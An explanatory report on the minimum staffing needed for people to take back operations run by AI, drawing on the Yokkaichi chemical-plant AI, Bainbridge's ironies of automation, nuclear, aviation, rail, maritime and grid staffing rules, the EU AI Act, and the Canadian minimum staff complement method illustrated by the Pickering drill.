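# How many people must remain to take back operations run by AI

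## What taking back control means and who it needs

Companies and public services have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) run operations such as parts of chemical plants, vehicle fleets, customer service and software development. Sometimes people have to take the work back because the AI has failed, an intruder has got into it, or the staff no longer trust what it is doing. *Take-back* means people assuming control of an operation that AI or other automation was running. An operation's *staffing floor* is the smallest number of qualified people, counted by role, who must be available at all times to take it back. Nobody appears to have published a tested floor for an operation run by AI. Most of the evidence comes from older automation in control rooms and cockpits, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

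A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, is a small-scale example of what take-back involves. ENEOS Materials uses it to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant's conventional control system could not balance the column by itself, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In January 2022 an AI trained by trial and error on a simulator took over both valves. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover and has now been in routine use for more than four years. Operators can stop it, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block dangerous actions) stay active throughout.

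If the night shift stops the AI, the conventional control system carries on with everything it handled before, and an operator goes back to adjusting the two valves by hand. The operator has to make four rounds of adjustments an hour, or 48 in a twelve-hour shift, on top of their existing work. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* remembered manual control as a heavy workload, and one said that a person cannot operate both valves at once, as the AI does. The AI also cut the column's steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, so going back would use roughly two-thirds more steam.

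One of the team said that if things go wrong, "we can simply stop the AI". That may be right, but Yokogawa supplied the AI, wrote one of these accounts and sponsored the other. Neither account gives the number of people on a shift or mentions a drill in which today's operators ran the column without the AI.

### Three aims

How many people the shift needs depends on its goal. The goal may be only to reach a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave the operation without causing harm, such as a shut-down reactor or a parked car. It may be to keep going in a *reversion mode*, the defined way of running the operation without its usual automation, often more slowly or with less output. Or it may be to restore full output. At Yokkaichi, these would mean, respectively, shutting the column down, working the valves by hand, and recovering the AI's steam savings. If the remark about the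 two valves is right, operators couldn't recover those savings by hand, however many there were, and the job would fall to whoever can repair the AI.

Bringing a process to a safe state can take very few people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, advised designers to make shut-down automatic wherever this is simple and cheap. Manual shut-down works if the process can wait several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. Some failures, such as those in a pressurized water reactor, develop within seconds, and only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. Extra staff cannot help on that timescale. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. An aircraft in flight has no safe shut-down state, so someone or something has to stabilize it and keep flying it.

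A driverless car can usually pull over, and a company training an AI model can stop the training run. For them, take-back may only have to reach a safe state in the first hours. But hospitals and the power grids that supply them have to keep running because patients depend on them. The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed CI Fortify, a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) initiative to keep essential services running in an emergency instead of shutting them down completely. Australia has a programme of the same name.

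Both programmes concern cyberattacks and indicate how long people may have to cope. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure should be able to cut their vital systems off from every other network for three months while maintaining critical services. The agency expects that staff will have to do by hand most of the automated work that normally passes between those systems and other networks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA is planning for "weeks to months". A guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its foreign partners tells operators to ask what their critical customers need and to set a service target accordingly, in megawatts or in gallons of water a day. Operators need that target before they can work out how many staff a reversion mode requires.

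In their 2025 guidance, the agencies acknowledge that an operator's ability to isolate its systems depends partly on staffing levels, but they do not specify a level. Losing the network connection is also not quite the same as an AI failure. An AI hosted on a vendor's servers would become unavailable, while one installed inside the plant might keep running.

Restoring full output requires different people, who can rebuild the control systems, find out what went wrong with the AI and check it before it regains its authority. Many of them work for suppliers. The 2026 guide warns that in a crisis operators will compete for the same vendors, integrators and incident responders, so a company that relies on five outside specialists may be relying on the same five as another company.

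### What a staffing floor consists of

Planners count a floor in *posts*, which are positions that someone must fill at every hour. Each post takes several employees to cover. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave, illness and training. The employees needed to keep all the posts filled make up the *roster*. The number of posts depends on the *limiting scenario*, the credible event that needs the most people. In an invented example, running a unit without its optimizer takes two operators on a quiet night and four if a pump is also leaking. If the leak is credible, the floor is four posts.

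The longer people must run an operation, the more of them it takes to fill the same posts. Two people alternating twelve-hour shifts could cover one post for 72 hours, though they would be tired by the end. Covering it for three months would take about 2,200 hours and need a proper roster.

Taking back control requires people who are present and have the skill to do the work, access to the systems, and practice working together. A shortage of any one of these can make the others useless.

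The most obvious need is enough people. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. This works as long as the centre can handle the calls. Once the assistant works well, the firm has good reason to cut the centre's staff, and at some point those who remain, however skilled and well rehearsed, can no longer answer all the calls they would get if the assistant failed. Chemical plants went through something similar with older automation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had noticed sites reducing their operating teams and was concerned that this could weaken their control of emergencies, so it commissioned the method for checking staffing in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001).

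A loss of skill is harder to notice. A full crew at the Yokkaichi valves could have every password they need and a well-rehearsed plan, but if none of them has turned those valves in four years, they may well make the column less steady.

A crew that has everything else it needs can still fail if it lacks access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists login and address directories shared with the office network among the hidden dependencies of industrial networks. When a plant disconnects the office network to protect itself, capable operators may be unable to log in to their own consoles. Access also includes permission. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

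Practice, unlike skill, is a property of the whole crew and its equipment. Skilled operators may still find, halfway through an event, that two procedures require the same person at once. Testing each part separately tends to miss such conflicts. The Australian agency recommends that operators periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only one or a few may not expose every dependency. The equivalent for staffing is an *integrated drill*, in which control-room and field staff work through a whole event together with only the minimum staff present.

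### Why automation wears out its own backup

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why skill is the hardest of these to keep. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to step in when the automation fails. But stepping in takes abilities that people keep only by using them, and the automation has taken away their chances to do so.

Her argument starts with manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill deteriorates with disuse, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. Later researchers set out to measure how fast this happens. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore control the process like a beginner when he takes over. He then has trouble telling whether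 the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own actions, and correcting for his own corrections adds to his work. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time he takes over, when he ought to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

Knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and classroom instruction without practical exercises does not stick. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who takes over suddenly from automation has no time to do this. An engineer on call at home therefore adds to the headcount but can do little in the first minutes, when the response depends on whoever is already in the room and following the process. Even that person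 is unlikely to be following it closely. The studies Bainbridge cited found that people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

She also worried that later generations of operators would lack the skills that automated plants relied on in 1983. The people monitoring those plants had learned these skills as manual operators. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, regular practice on a simulator. She concluded that the automated systems that need people least often may need the greatest investment in operator training.

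*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper based on the process control and flight decks of forty years ago, but it still fits Yokkaichi uncomfortably well. One round every 15 minutes comes to about 35,000 a year, and operators do almost none of them when the AI runs without trouble. Anyone who joined the team after 2022 may never have controlled that column by hand. One of the plant's staff was more hopeful and told Yokogawa that people can gain new know-how by watching the AI, which sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of. Perhaps they can pick up a better strategy, but Bainbridge would answer that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, which watching doesn't provide.

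Her argument applies less well where the AI does something that people never did, because there is no old skill to preserve. The reversion mode then has to be a simpler way of working that people can manage. But the basic worry also appears in official guidance on AI. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warned in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* that industrial staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies recommend training and clear written procedures.

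### What current proposals ask for

A proposal from the AI safety community would require an institution to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, today. Its worked example is a petrochemical unit. The plant would list in advance the conditions for switching the AI off or limiting it to giving advice, such as corrupted sensor data, pressure nearing a trip limit, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Console operators would have the authority to do either without waiting for a distant AI team. The plant would set a time limit for reaching stable manual control, for instance 30 minutes, and test whether it could meet it. It would also record error rates without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill with the AI off.

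A plant that measured these things would soon learn whether its crew was too small. The proposal doesn't give a crew size, though, and its example of such an exercise is invented. The 72 hours are also about a thirtieth of the Australian three months, so a plant could pass by relying on overtime and goodwill and still lack the people for a second week.

British financial firms routinely name human oversight as their safeguard against AI failure, but Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He counts the human fallback as a control only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they exercise it often enough. His conditions do not include whether staff can get into the systems.

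He sorts a firm's AI systems by what happens when they become unavailable. A *substitutable* system has a replacement that the firm could adopt in an acceptable time. A *degradable* one can be replaced by a manual process or a simple set of rules without more disruption than the firm has decided it can tolerate. If an *irreducible* one fails, the service stops. Staffing decisions can move a system from one class to another. If a firm lets its manual process lapse, the AI that replaced it becomes irreducible, however the firm has classified it in its register.

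Shelby also points out that a firm can have enough fallback staff and still fail to call on them. An AI that is losing accuracy keeps delivering answers on time and in the right format, so every availability monitor shows a healthy service. He wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate the output may become before they treat the system as failed. He does not calculate how many people the contact centre would then need. His examples are stylized, and he describes his classification as qualitative.

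Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raise the same concern about American infrastructure as a whole. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, deepening reliance on it and leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They urge governments and companies to adopt remedies now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. Delay also makes it harder to keep staff who can take over. A plant that still employs the people who once ran it by hand can keep them in practice by having them run it manually for part of each shift. After they retire, it has to train their successors on a process that nobody there has ever run without the AI.

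## Staffing minimums written into law

Legislators and regulators have set minimum crews for reactors, airliners, trains and ships. Some rules set a fixed number, while others leave the operator to propose one and convince a regulator that it is enough. Few of these rules deal with AI, but they show what public authorities accepted when earlier automation raised the same question of how many people must remain.

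### Numbers fixed in advance

US nuclear law sets one of the most detailed minimums, in a table in section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A site with one reactor running must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. All four hold personal licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the senior operators may direct the others. While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room, with a second licensed person at the controls. During a shutdown, the minimum falls to one senior operator and one operator. Two running reactors that share a control room need five people in total, while two separate sites would need eight, so the rule allows for operators sharing some of the work.

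The present staffing minimums came out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Before the accident, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the rules required only a senior operator on site or on call and one licensed person at the controls. The NRC, the industry and other groups then studied staffing, and the NRC published the present rule in 1983. For the roster needed to fill its four posts, the guidance refers reviewers to an existing criterion for large plants, which requires enough licensed staff for five shift rotations, or at least 20 people for a single reactor.

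US airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Before a new type of airliner enters service, its manufacturer must also show that the proposed crew can handle the workload. Even if a manufacturer one day showed that a single pilot could, airlines would still have to carry two.

In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members per train. It made exceptions, including for some small railroads, and let others petition to run trains with one crew member if they supplied a risk assessment. Railroads challenged the rule in court.

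An inspector can enforce a fixed minimum by counting staff, and a company cannot negotiate a lower one for each site. But the number suits only one kind of machine. According to the NRC's guidance, the reactor table assumes large water-cooled plants and could require too many or too few operators at a plant of another design. The table also covers no more than three reactors per site. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) gives the agency's reviewers a method for judging requests to depart from the table.

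The best-known departure is NuScale's design for a plant of up to twelve small reactors, for which the NRC accepted a control-room crew of three. The NRC also let NuScale drop the shift technical advisor, an engineering post created after the Three Mile Island accident. Its reasons for dropping the advisor include a test of the control-room crew, an analysis of the operators' tasks, less reliance on operator action, a second senior operator who could help the supervisor, and ample time to call in others. Most of those reasons concern the plant and the time it gives the crew to respond. An AI that made a conventional reactor easier to run would not by itself give the crew more time when something went wrong.

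### Numbers the operator has to justify

Ships have long had legal staffing minimums. Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, the country where a ship is registered must issue a document stating the ship's minimum safe crew. Resolution A.1047(27) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted in 2011, describes how to set that minimum. The shipowner assesses the tasks on board, including those in an emergency, and proposes how many people of which ranks the ship needs. The authorities then weigh the proposal against the ship's size, engines, trading area, rest hours, support from shore and level of automation. An owner who automates more can therefore ask for a smaller crew, and whether that crew is large enough depends largely on how closely the authorities examine what happens when the automation stops.

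The NRC has now adopted a similar approach for new reactors. Its Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for reactors of any type, took effect at the end of April 2026 and was the agency's first new licensing framework since 1989 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). It requires each applicant to submit a staffing plan and has no table of operators. The requirement is in the section titled *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the government's online rule book.

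An applicant works out which functions keep the plant safe, then assigns each one to people, to automation or to the plant's physical features. If the plant needs human action, the applicant proposes the number, positions and qualifications of its operators in every mode of operation. It must support the proposal with human-factors analysis, which examines what people can reliably do with the equipment and time they have. If the NRC approves the plan, the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* require the company to keep that many people, but the number applies only to that plant.

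The NRC's reviewers are supposed to check more than the total number of staff. The plan should state how many reactors each operator looks after, what other jobs that operator does, and how the minimum changes with the state of the plant. These details matter because, as the NRC (2026) explained in its replies to public comments on the rule, some designers want operators to take on other work around the site, and an operator who is out in the plant cannot hear an alarm in the control room. That operator would still count towards the minimum despite being away from the control room for part of the shift.

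Part 53 also requires that the people on shift have access to engineering expertise for situations their procedures and training do not cover. The engineer may be off site, in which case the NRC's guidance defines response time as the time taken to answer a call for help. This is a sensible way to supply knowledge, but it doesn't add anyone on site to do the work.

The draft rule would have required numbers for support staff too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called this excessive for maintenance and equipment checks, and the NRC agreed to remove the word "numbers". A plan must still describe the positions and responsibilities that cover maintenance, radiation protection, fire brigades, security and emergency response, but it need not give a count. An approved plan would therefore show the minimum control-room crew, but might not show how many people could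 go out and close a valve.

### Reactors that need no operator to stay safe

Part 53 also provides for plants that can deal with an accident without human help. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls these "self-reliant-mitigation" plants and requires only enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and to make sure that someone is always responsible for them. Plants that need people to act in an accident are called "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants and follow the procedure above.

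To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must stay within radiation dose limits in its design-basis accidents, the accidents engineers must design for, without relying on anyone to act. Its defence in depth, the layers of protection that back one another up, must not rely on human action either. Operators at these plants work under a general licence, which covers anyone in the job who meets the training and examination requirements. They need no medical examination or personal application. In its analysis of the draft rule, the NRC estimated the saving at about two million dollars per facility.

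Industry commenters wanted the test to include a time limit, such as 72 hours without operator action. The NRC refused because, in its view, lasting for an arbitrary period proves little unless the plant has reached a defined end state by then. A similar doubt applies to the AI safety proposal's target of 72 hours without AI. Lasting three days is useful, but by the end the plant also needs to be safely shut down or have enough people to carry on.

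Another commenter asked the NRC to list digital software and controls among the features that could help a plant qualify. The agency refused that too, because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or engineered protections against human error. But in another reply it let applicants meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. It also wrote that the deciding factor is whether safety relies on the operator, regardless of how autonomous the plant is. These replies are hard to reconcile for a plant automated by AI. If safety depended on the AI working, the plant could need no human action according to the analysis, but a good deal of it if the AI failed.

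Operators in both classes must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. The draft rule required this only for operators of self-reliant plants, but the NRC extended it to the other class after a commenter pointed out that those operators might also be off site. The requirement legally guarantees access, one of the four things that take-back needs, but only for the first and simplest step.

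A further proposal, Part 57, would apply to microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's May 2026 notice in the Federal Register defines an "operator-independent" plant as one that stays within a dose limit with no operator action. A staffing plan would again replace the fixed table. The NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, lists remote and autonomous operation as possibilities, and *NRC Unveils Part 57*, in Power Magazine, reported that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. Some sites might have no staff present, and the proposal includes a rule on how often companies must inventory certain fuel there.

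Part 57 is not yet law. Public comments closed on 15 June, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under that order.

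### Whether the floor can be zero

These rules rest on a serious argument. Suppose a small reactor shuts itself down and sheds its heat through gravity and natural convection, whatever its operators do, and that even the worst accident its designers can imagine gives nobody outside a dangerous dose. More operators would then add cost and chances for error without making anyone safer. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, argues in *Part 57* that rules developed for large plants may add cost and delay at low-consequence reactors without a matching gain in safety. If so, almost nobody is needed to protect the public from such a reactor.

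The argument seems right, but the NRC has not accepted a minimum of zero, even for these plants. Continual monitoring under Part 53 requires at least one post, which takes at least four employees to staff around the clock. If that post could cover 20 reactors, the minimum would be about a fifth of an employee per reactor.

The NRC keeps a role for people partly because its own analysis might be incomplete. It writes in the Federal Register that it "cannot predict every possible scenario" a plant might encounter. Operators at the safest class of plant would therefore have the authority to depart from the licence conditions in an emergency. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called such reactors "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". The safety case does not rely on these operators, and their main purpose is to deal with whatever it fails to cover. The NRC expects that operators at some plants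 could go very long periods without needing to work the reactor controls by hand, which is an extreme form of the problem Bainbridge described.

The zero-floor argument has a bigger gap when people depend on the reactor's output, because it covers only the first of the three aims of take-back, reaching a safe state. A reactor that has shut itself down is harmless but produces no electricity. If it was supplying a hospital or an isolated town, somebody has to find out why it stopped, repair it and start it again. Part 53 implies this by requiring operators of self-reliant plants to be able to "promptly dispatch operations and maintenance personnel", which is possible only if such personnel exist. After the trade association's objection, though, the staffing plan does not have to include their number.

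Suppose one operator oversees 20 identical reactors that run the same control software. The operator can manage a fault in one of them, but then a bad update makes the software untrustworthy and all 20 shut down. If each reactor needs two hours of the operator's attention before it can restart, the last one comes back after 40 hours of work, plus the time the operator needs for sleep. Radiation has harmed no one, but a company that set its staffing minimum by looking at one reactor at a time would have picked the wrong limiting scenario.

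The argument carries over to other AI-run operations only where something besides the AI brings them to a safe state, as gravity can when software fails. The alarms and interlocks at the Yokkaichi plant come closer to this than a second AI monitoring the first, because they stay active when the AI is off. A company that wanted to claim a staffing minimum near zero would have to show that its protections do not depend on the system that might fail, and that its customers can do without the service for as long as repairs take.

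### Operations that cannot simply stop

Regulators have been more cautious with aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a plan to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In 2025 it concluded, partly from simulator work, that with present cockpit designs nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included fatigue, the flying pilot falling ill, the resting pilot being groggy after waking, and the loss of cross-checking.

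Those who wanted to allow flying with one pilot at the controls had to prove to EASA that it was safe, and they had not done so. EASA did not have to prove it was unsafe. Putting the same burden on employers would matter a great deal for AI, since hardly anyone has yet tested how a smaller crew copes when the AI fails. If employers had to prove that a smaller crew was enough, they could not cut staff just because nobody had shown that it was too small.

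The IMO scheduled a non-binding code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and a binding one to take effect in 2032. During the drafting, member states agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who could be ashore but should have the means to intervene. This establishes who is responsible but gives little guidance on how many people a ship needs. A master ashore can steer the ship as long as the link works, but cannot put out a fire in its engine room.

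Power grids have to balance supply and demand continuously. In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory standards, requires grid operators to fill their real-time control positions with people who hold its certificate, but it does not prescribe how many positions there should be. Grid operators must also have backup control arrangements that they can bring fully into use within two hours of losing the main centre, and they must test them every year.

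These rules protect against a fire or flood at the main centre, but they might not protect against an AI failure. If both centres used the same AI tool, or forecasts from the same vendor, certified operators who moved to the backup could get the same bad advice there. The standard would offer better protection if the backup could run without the tool. This reversion mode would need its own headcount, because operators would have to take back the work the AI had been doing.

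### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

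The articles set no general headcount. They set a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for some police and border uses. These people check individual results and would not be able to take over the system's work.

Competence, authority and a way to stop the system cover part of what take-back requires. What the articles leave out is the work that follows. Article 26 also tells organizations to suspend the use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A water company that obeyed would switch the AI off, and neither article requires it to have enough people to run the supply without it. One well-trained overseer with a stop button could satisfy the oversight duties at a plant that needed six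 people to keep the water flowing. (The six are invented, but the Act would not help anyone find the true figure.)

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for uses such as power and water supply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

### How much evidence lies behind the numbers

Some legal staffing minimums rest on a good deal of analysis, while others owe as much to judgement and negotiation. Before the 2024 two-person rule for US trains, the Federal Railroad Administration had proposed a similar rule in 2016, after a runaway oil train with a crew of one killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. It conceded at the time that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, under a new administration, and returned to the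 idea under the next. These reversals are more clearly linked to elections than to better data, though better data may also have played some part.

The minimum of two pilots in the cockpit was also contested. Many earlier airliners carried a flight engineer as well, and when manufacturers designed new jets for a crew of two, the pilots' union pressed to keep the third crew member. A presidential task force settled the dispute in 1981 by concluding that two people could fly the new aircraft safely. Decades of flying have since supported that judgement, but we can learn little from them about going from two pilots to one, because the remaining pilot would have nobody to take over.

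A staffing minimum in a statute is weak evidence of how many people are needed to take back operations from AI. It is better evidence of which arguments persuaded a regulator, and in the nuclear case these are unusually well documented. The nuclear documents are most useful for their method, which is to list the functions, decide who or what performs each one, and test whether the proposed crew can cope. Canada's nuclear regulator requires a similar analysis for the "minimum staff complement", the number and qualifications of workers who must always be available. An operator could do this analysis for an AI-run plant, then repeat it with the AI unavailable.

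Existing plants may need this most. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its older licensing rules. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) lists 17 main changes, none of which concerns the operator table. A large reactor under those rules must still have two senior operators and two operators, even if its owner gives more of their work to software. The table protects those four jobs, but having four operators doesn't establish that they could still run the plant without the software.

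## Calculating how many people are needed

The US table of reactor operators can't be used to work out a number for a plant it doesn't cover. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) instead expects each plant to list the events it might face, work out what people would have to do in each, and run a drill to check that a crew of the proposed size can do it. *Minimum Staff Complement* (2015), a report the CNSC commissioned from the simulation and training company CAE, compared this approach with other countries' rules. It found that most of the other regulators did not appear to require plants to set, test and maintain a staffing minimum to the same degree. Canada also counts workers without an operating licence, such as maintenance and emergency staff, whom the US table leaves out.

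The method should apply fairly well to operations run by AI, because it starts from the work people would have to do, not the technology that normally does it. But nuclear plants have staff who know how long each job takes and long records of equipment failures, and a site run by AI may have neither.

### From a list of events to a number of posts

Planners have to decide what taking back operations must achieve before they calculate how many people they need. According to CAE, navies traditionally gave a ship enough crew to fight and repair battle damage at the same time. More recently they have moved towards stopping the fight until the damage is under control, which takes fewer people but has its own drawbacks. An AI-run plant that must keep producing while its staff find out what went wrong is closer to the traditional warship, because it needs enough people to do both at once.

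The next step is to list the credible events. In *REGDOC-2.2.5, Minimum Staff Complement*, the CNSC tells plants to look for the events that need the most people in each operating state. Engineers find candidates in the plant's safety report and in its probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely various combinations of failures are. They group events that call for a similar response and keep the most demanding one in each group as a possible limiting scenario.

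The staffing calculation for an AI-run site would also have to include the AI's own failures. The AI might stop, it might keep running but give wrong instructions, or staff might have to shut it off because an intruder has got in. Planners should combine each of these failures with an ordinary problem, such as a storm or a broken pump. Few sites will have enough data to estimate how likely the combinations are, so planners will have to rely largely on judgement to decide which are credible.

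For each limiting scenario, analysts then break the response into tasks and note who does each one, where, and in what order. They have to include the time people spend being briefed, fetching equipment, putting on protective clothing, walking to the job and checking the result. Local rules can change the count a great deal. For example, one plant described in *Minimum Staff Complement* (Dolecki and McRobbie, 2011) always sends field operators out in pairs during an emergency.

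Analysts then compare the time each task takes with the time available. In an invented example, an AI that controls the pumps at a waterworks fails in a storm, and staff have 40 minutes to set three pumps by hand before a tank overflows. Each pump takes 25 minutes, including the walk. The job needs three people, or six if they have to work in pairs, because anyone who took a second pump would finish after 50 minutes, ten minutes too late. Dividing the 75 minutes of total work by the 40 minutes available would wrongly suggest that two people are enough.

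Noticing the problem also uses up some of the available time. If the AI misjudges the inflow and the staff take 20 minutes to notice, they have 20 minutes left for a 25-minute job, and no number of people can do it in time. The waterworks would need an earlier warning, a faster way of setting the pumps or a bigger tank.

Analysts next put all the tasks on a timeline and count how many people in each role are busy at once. This shows where one person has been assigned two jobs at the same time. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991), which followed an event at the Maine Yankee plant, warned that if nobody checks, a shift might have too few people to perform all the functions an event requires.

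The floor for each role is the largest number of people that any scenario requires in that role. Dolecki and McRobbie, who worked for the CNSC, explain that the worst event for maintenance staff may not be the worst for the station as a whole. The figures below are for the same waterworks and are also invented.

| Scenario | Console operators | Field operators | Control technicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
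| AI fails in a storm | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| AI has been adding the wrong chemical doses | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| AI and control network both fail | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| **Floor** | **4** | **6** | **4** | **14** |

The waterworks needs 14 posts even though no single scenario requires more than nine people. If everyone could do all three jobs, nine would be enough, but each would have to keep up three sets of skills.

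Another method is to set the number of people first and design the system around it. Aircraft makers do this with pilots and cockpits, according to CAE. A company installing an AI could likewise decide to keep six people on shift and design a reversion mode that six people can run. It would still have to show that six are enough, as aircraft makers do for their crews.

### What happened at Pickering

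Ontario Power Generation was the first company to apply the full Canadian method, at its Pickering nuclear station in 2009 and 2010. Shoukas, Vieira and Phyland, who worked for the company and its contractor, describe the project in *Implementation of CNSC Regulatory Guide G-323 at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station*. Dolecki and McRobbie give the regulator's view of what is almost certainly the same project, though they do not name the plant.

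Pickering had previously based its staff complement on a loss-of-coolant accident, in which one reactor leaks the fluid that cools its fuel. Its planners had assumed this accident needed the most people because several teams have to coordinate their response, and they had relied mainly on the operations department. The new project brought in specialists in reactor safety, emergency planning, training and human factors. They chose four scenarios for detailed study: an earthquake, a steam-pipe break at Pickering B, a loss of coolant combined with the loss of the electricity grid at Pickering A, and the same combination at Pickering B.

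The earthquake needed the most people, 78, compared with an existing complement of 82. An earthquake requires staff at every reactor to act at the same time, although a loss of coolant may be more serious for the reactor where it happens. A fault in AI software shared by several units would probably have a similar effect to the earthquake.

To get the task times, analysts interviewed at least one person from every role. When estimates differed, the analysts used the more cautious one. They then timed operators walking through the field tasks. In the project Dolecki and McRobbie describe, these walk-throughs revealed poor labelling, mistakes in procedures and one safety action that staff could not finish within its time limit. After the company changed the plant and the procedure, the same people could finish it in time.

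Operators also rated their workload after each exercise on NASA's Task Load Index, which has six scales from 0 to 100, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A score of 80 or more on any scale led to a closer look at the task. The project team had to choose that threshold because nobody has formally defined how much workload on this index is too much. CAE later recommended that the CNSC give clearer directions on which measurements would prove a complement valid.

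The last phase was an integrated drill of the earthquake. Crews first worked through it in the control-room simulators. Then staff at the station used the times and plant readings from the simulator while field operators went to the real equipment. Pickering A's staff stayed in their control room, which can withstand an earthquake, but Pickering B's staff had to move to secondary control areas because their control room cannot. When a piece of equipment would have taken time to respond, the operator waited that long before starting another task.

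About an hour into the drill, Pickering A needed all 20 of its operations staff. Pickering B's need peaked shortly before the two-hour mark, at 19 of its 24. The crews met the time limits for the safety actions. The station had four more posts than the analysis required, but operations at Pickering A had no one to spare. If an operator there had been injured at that point, Pickering A would have been one person short unless Pickering B could lend it someone qualified.

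The licensed operators, the supervisors and the shift manager had the highest workloads. The main difficulties were using the emergency communications system and overseeing several reactors with staff in different places. Shoukas and colleagues recommended more training on both. More field operators would not have solved these problems and might have made them worse, because the supervisors would have had more people to direct.

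Pickering's result has several limits. Operators did not have to turn valves during the timed walk-throughs, and estimated from experience how long turning them would take. At a site where an AI has worked the valves for years, such an estimate might be little better than a guess. The field tasks in the final drill were simulated too. The exercises took too long for the team to always repeat them, so some task times may come from a single attempt.

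The drill also covered only part of the complement. The two operations crews add up to 44 posts, which presumably leaves 38 for other groups. Some of these were maintenance staff with emergency duties. The project assumed that those duties would keep them busy throughout, and relied on the station's regular drills to show whether there were enough of them. The analysis stopped eight hours after the event began, on the assumption that by then the plant would be stable or more people would have arrived.

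### Designing an integrated drill

The CNSC recommends regular drills with only the minimum complement taking part. In them, the crew should be able to follow the procedures in time, keep the plant stable, communicate, stay aware of the plant's condition and cope with the workload. Dolecki and McRobbie suggest working up to these drills in stages. Experts first talk through the event at a table and estimate the times. Field staff then walk the routes, and finally everyone responds together. At the plant they describe, the final drill exposed problems with communication, command and training that the earlier stages had missed.

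They also advise setting the pass marks and the end point before the exercise begins. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that a late action was close enough.

A drill at an AI-run site would have to turn off the AI that controls the process and any other AI that staff use to rank alarms, search the procedures or write the shift log, because they may all fail together. If the organizers leave the other AI on, they will probably underestimate how many people the site needs. Anyone outside the minimum crew also has to stay out of the drill, including an engineer who happens to be in the building and could help.

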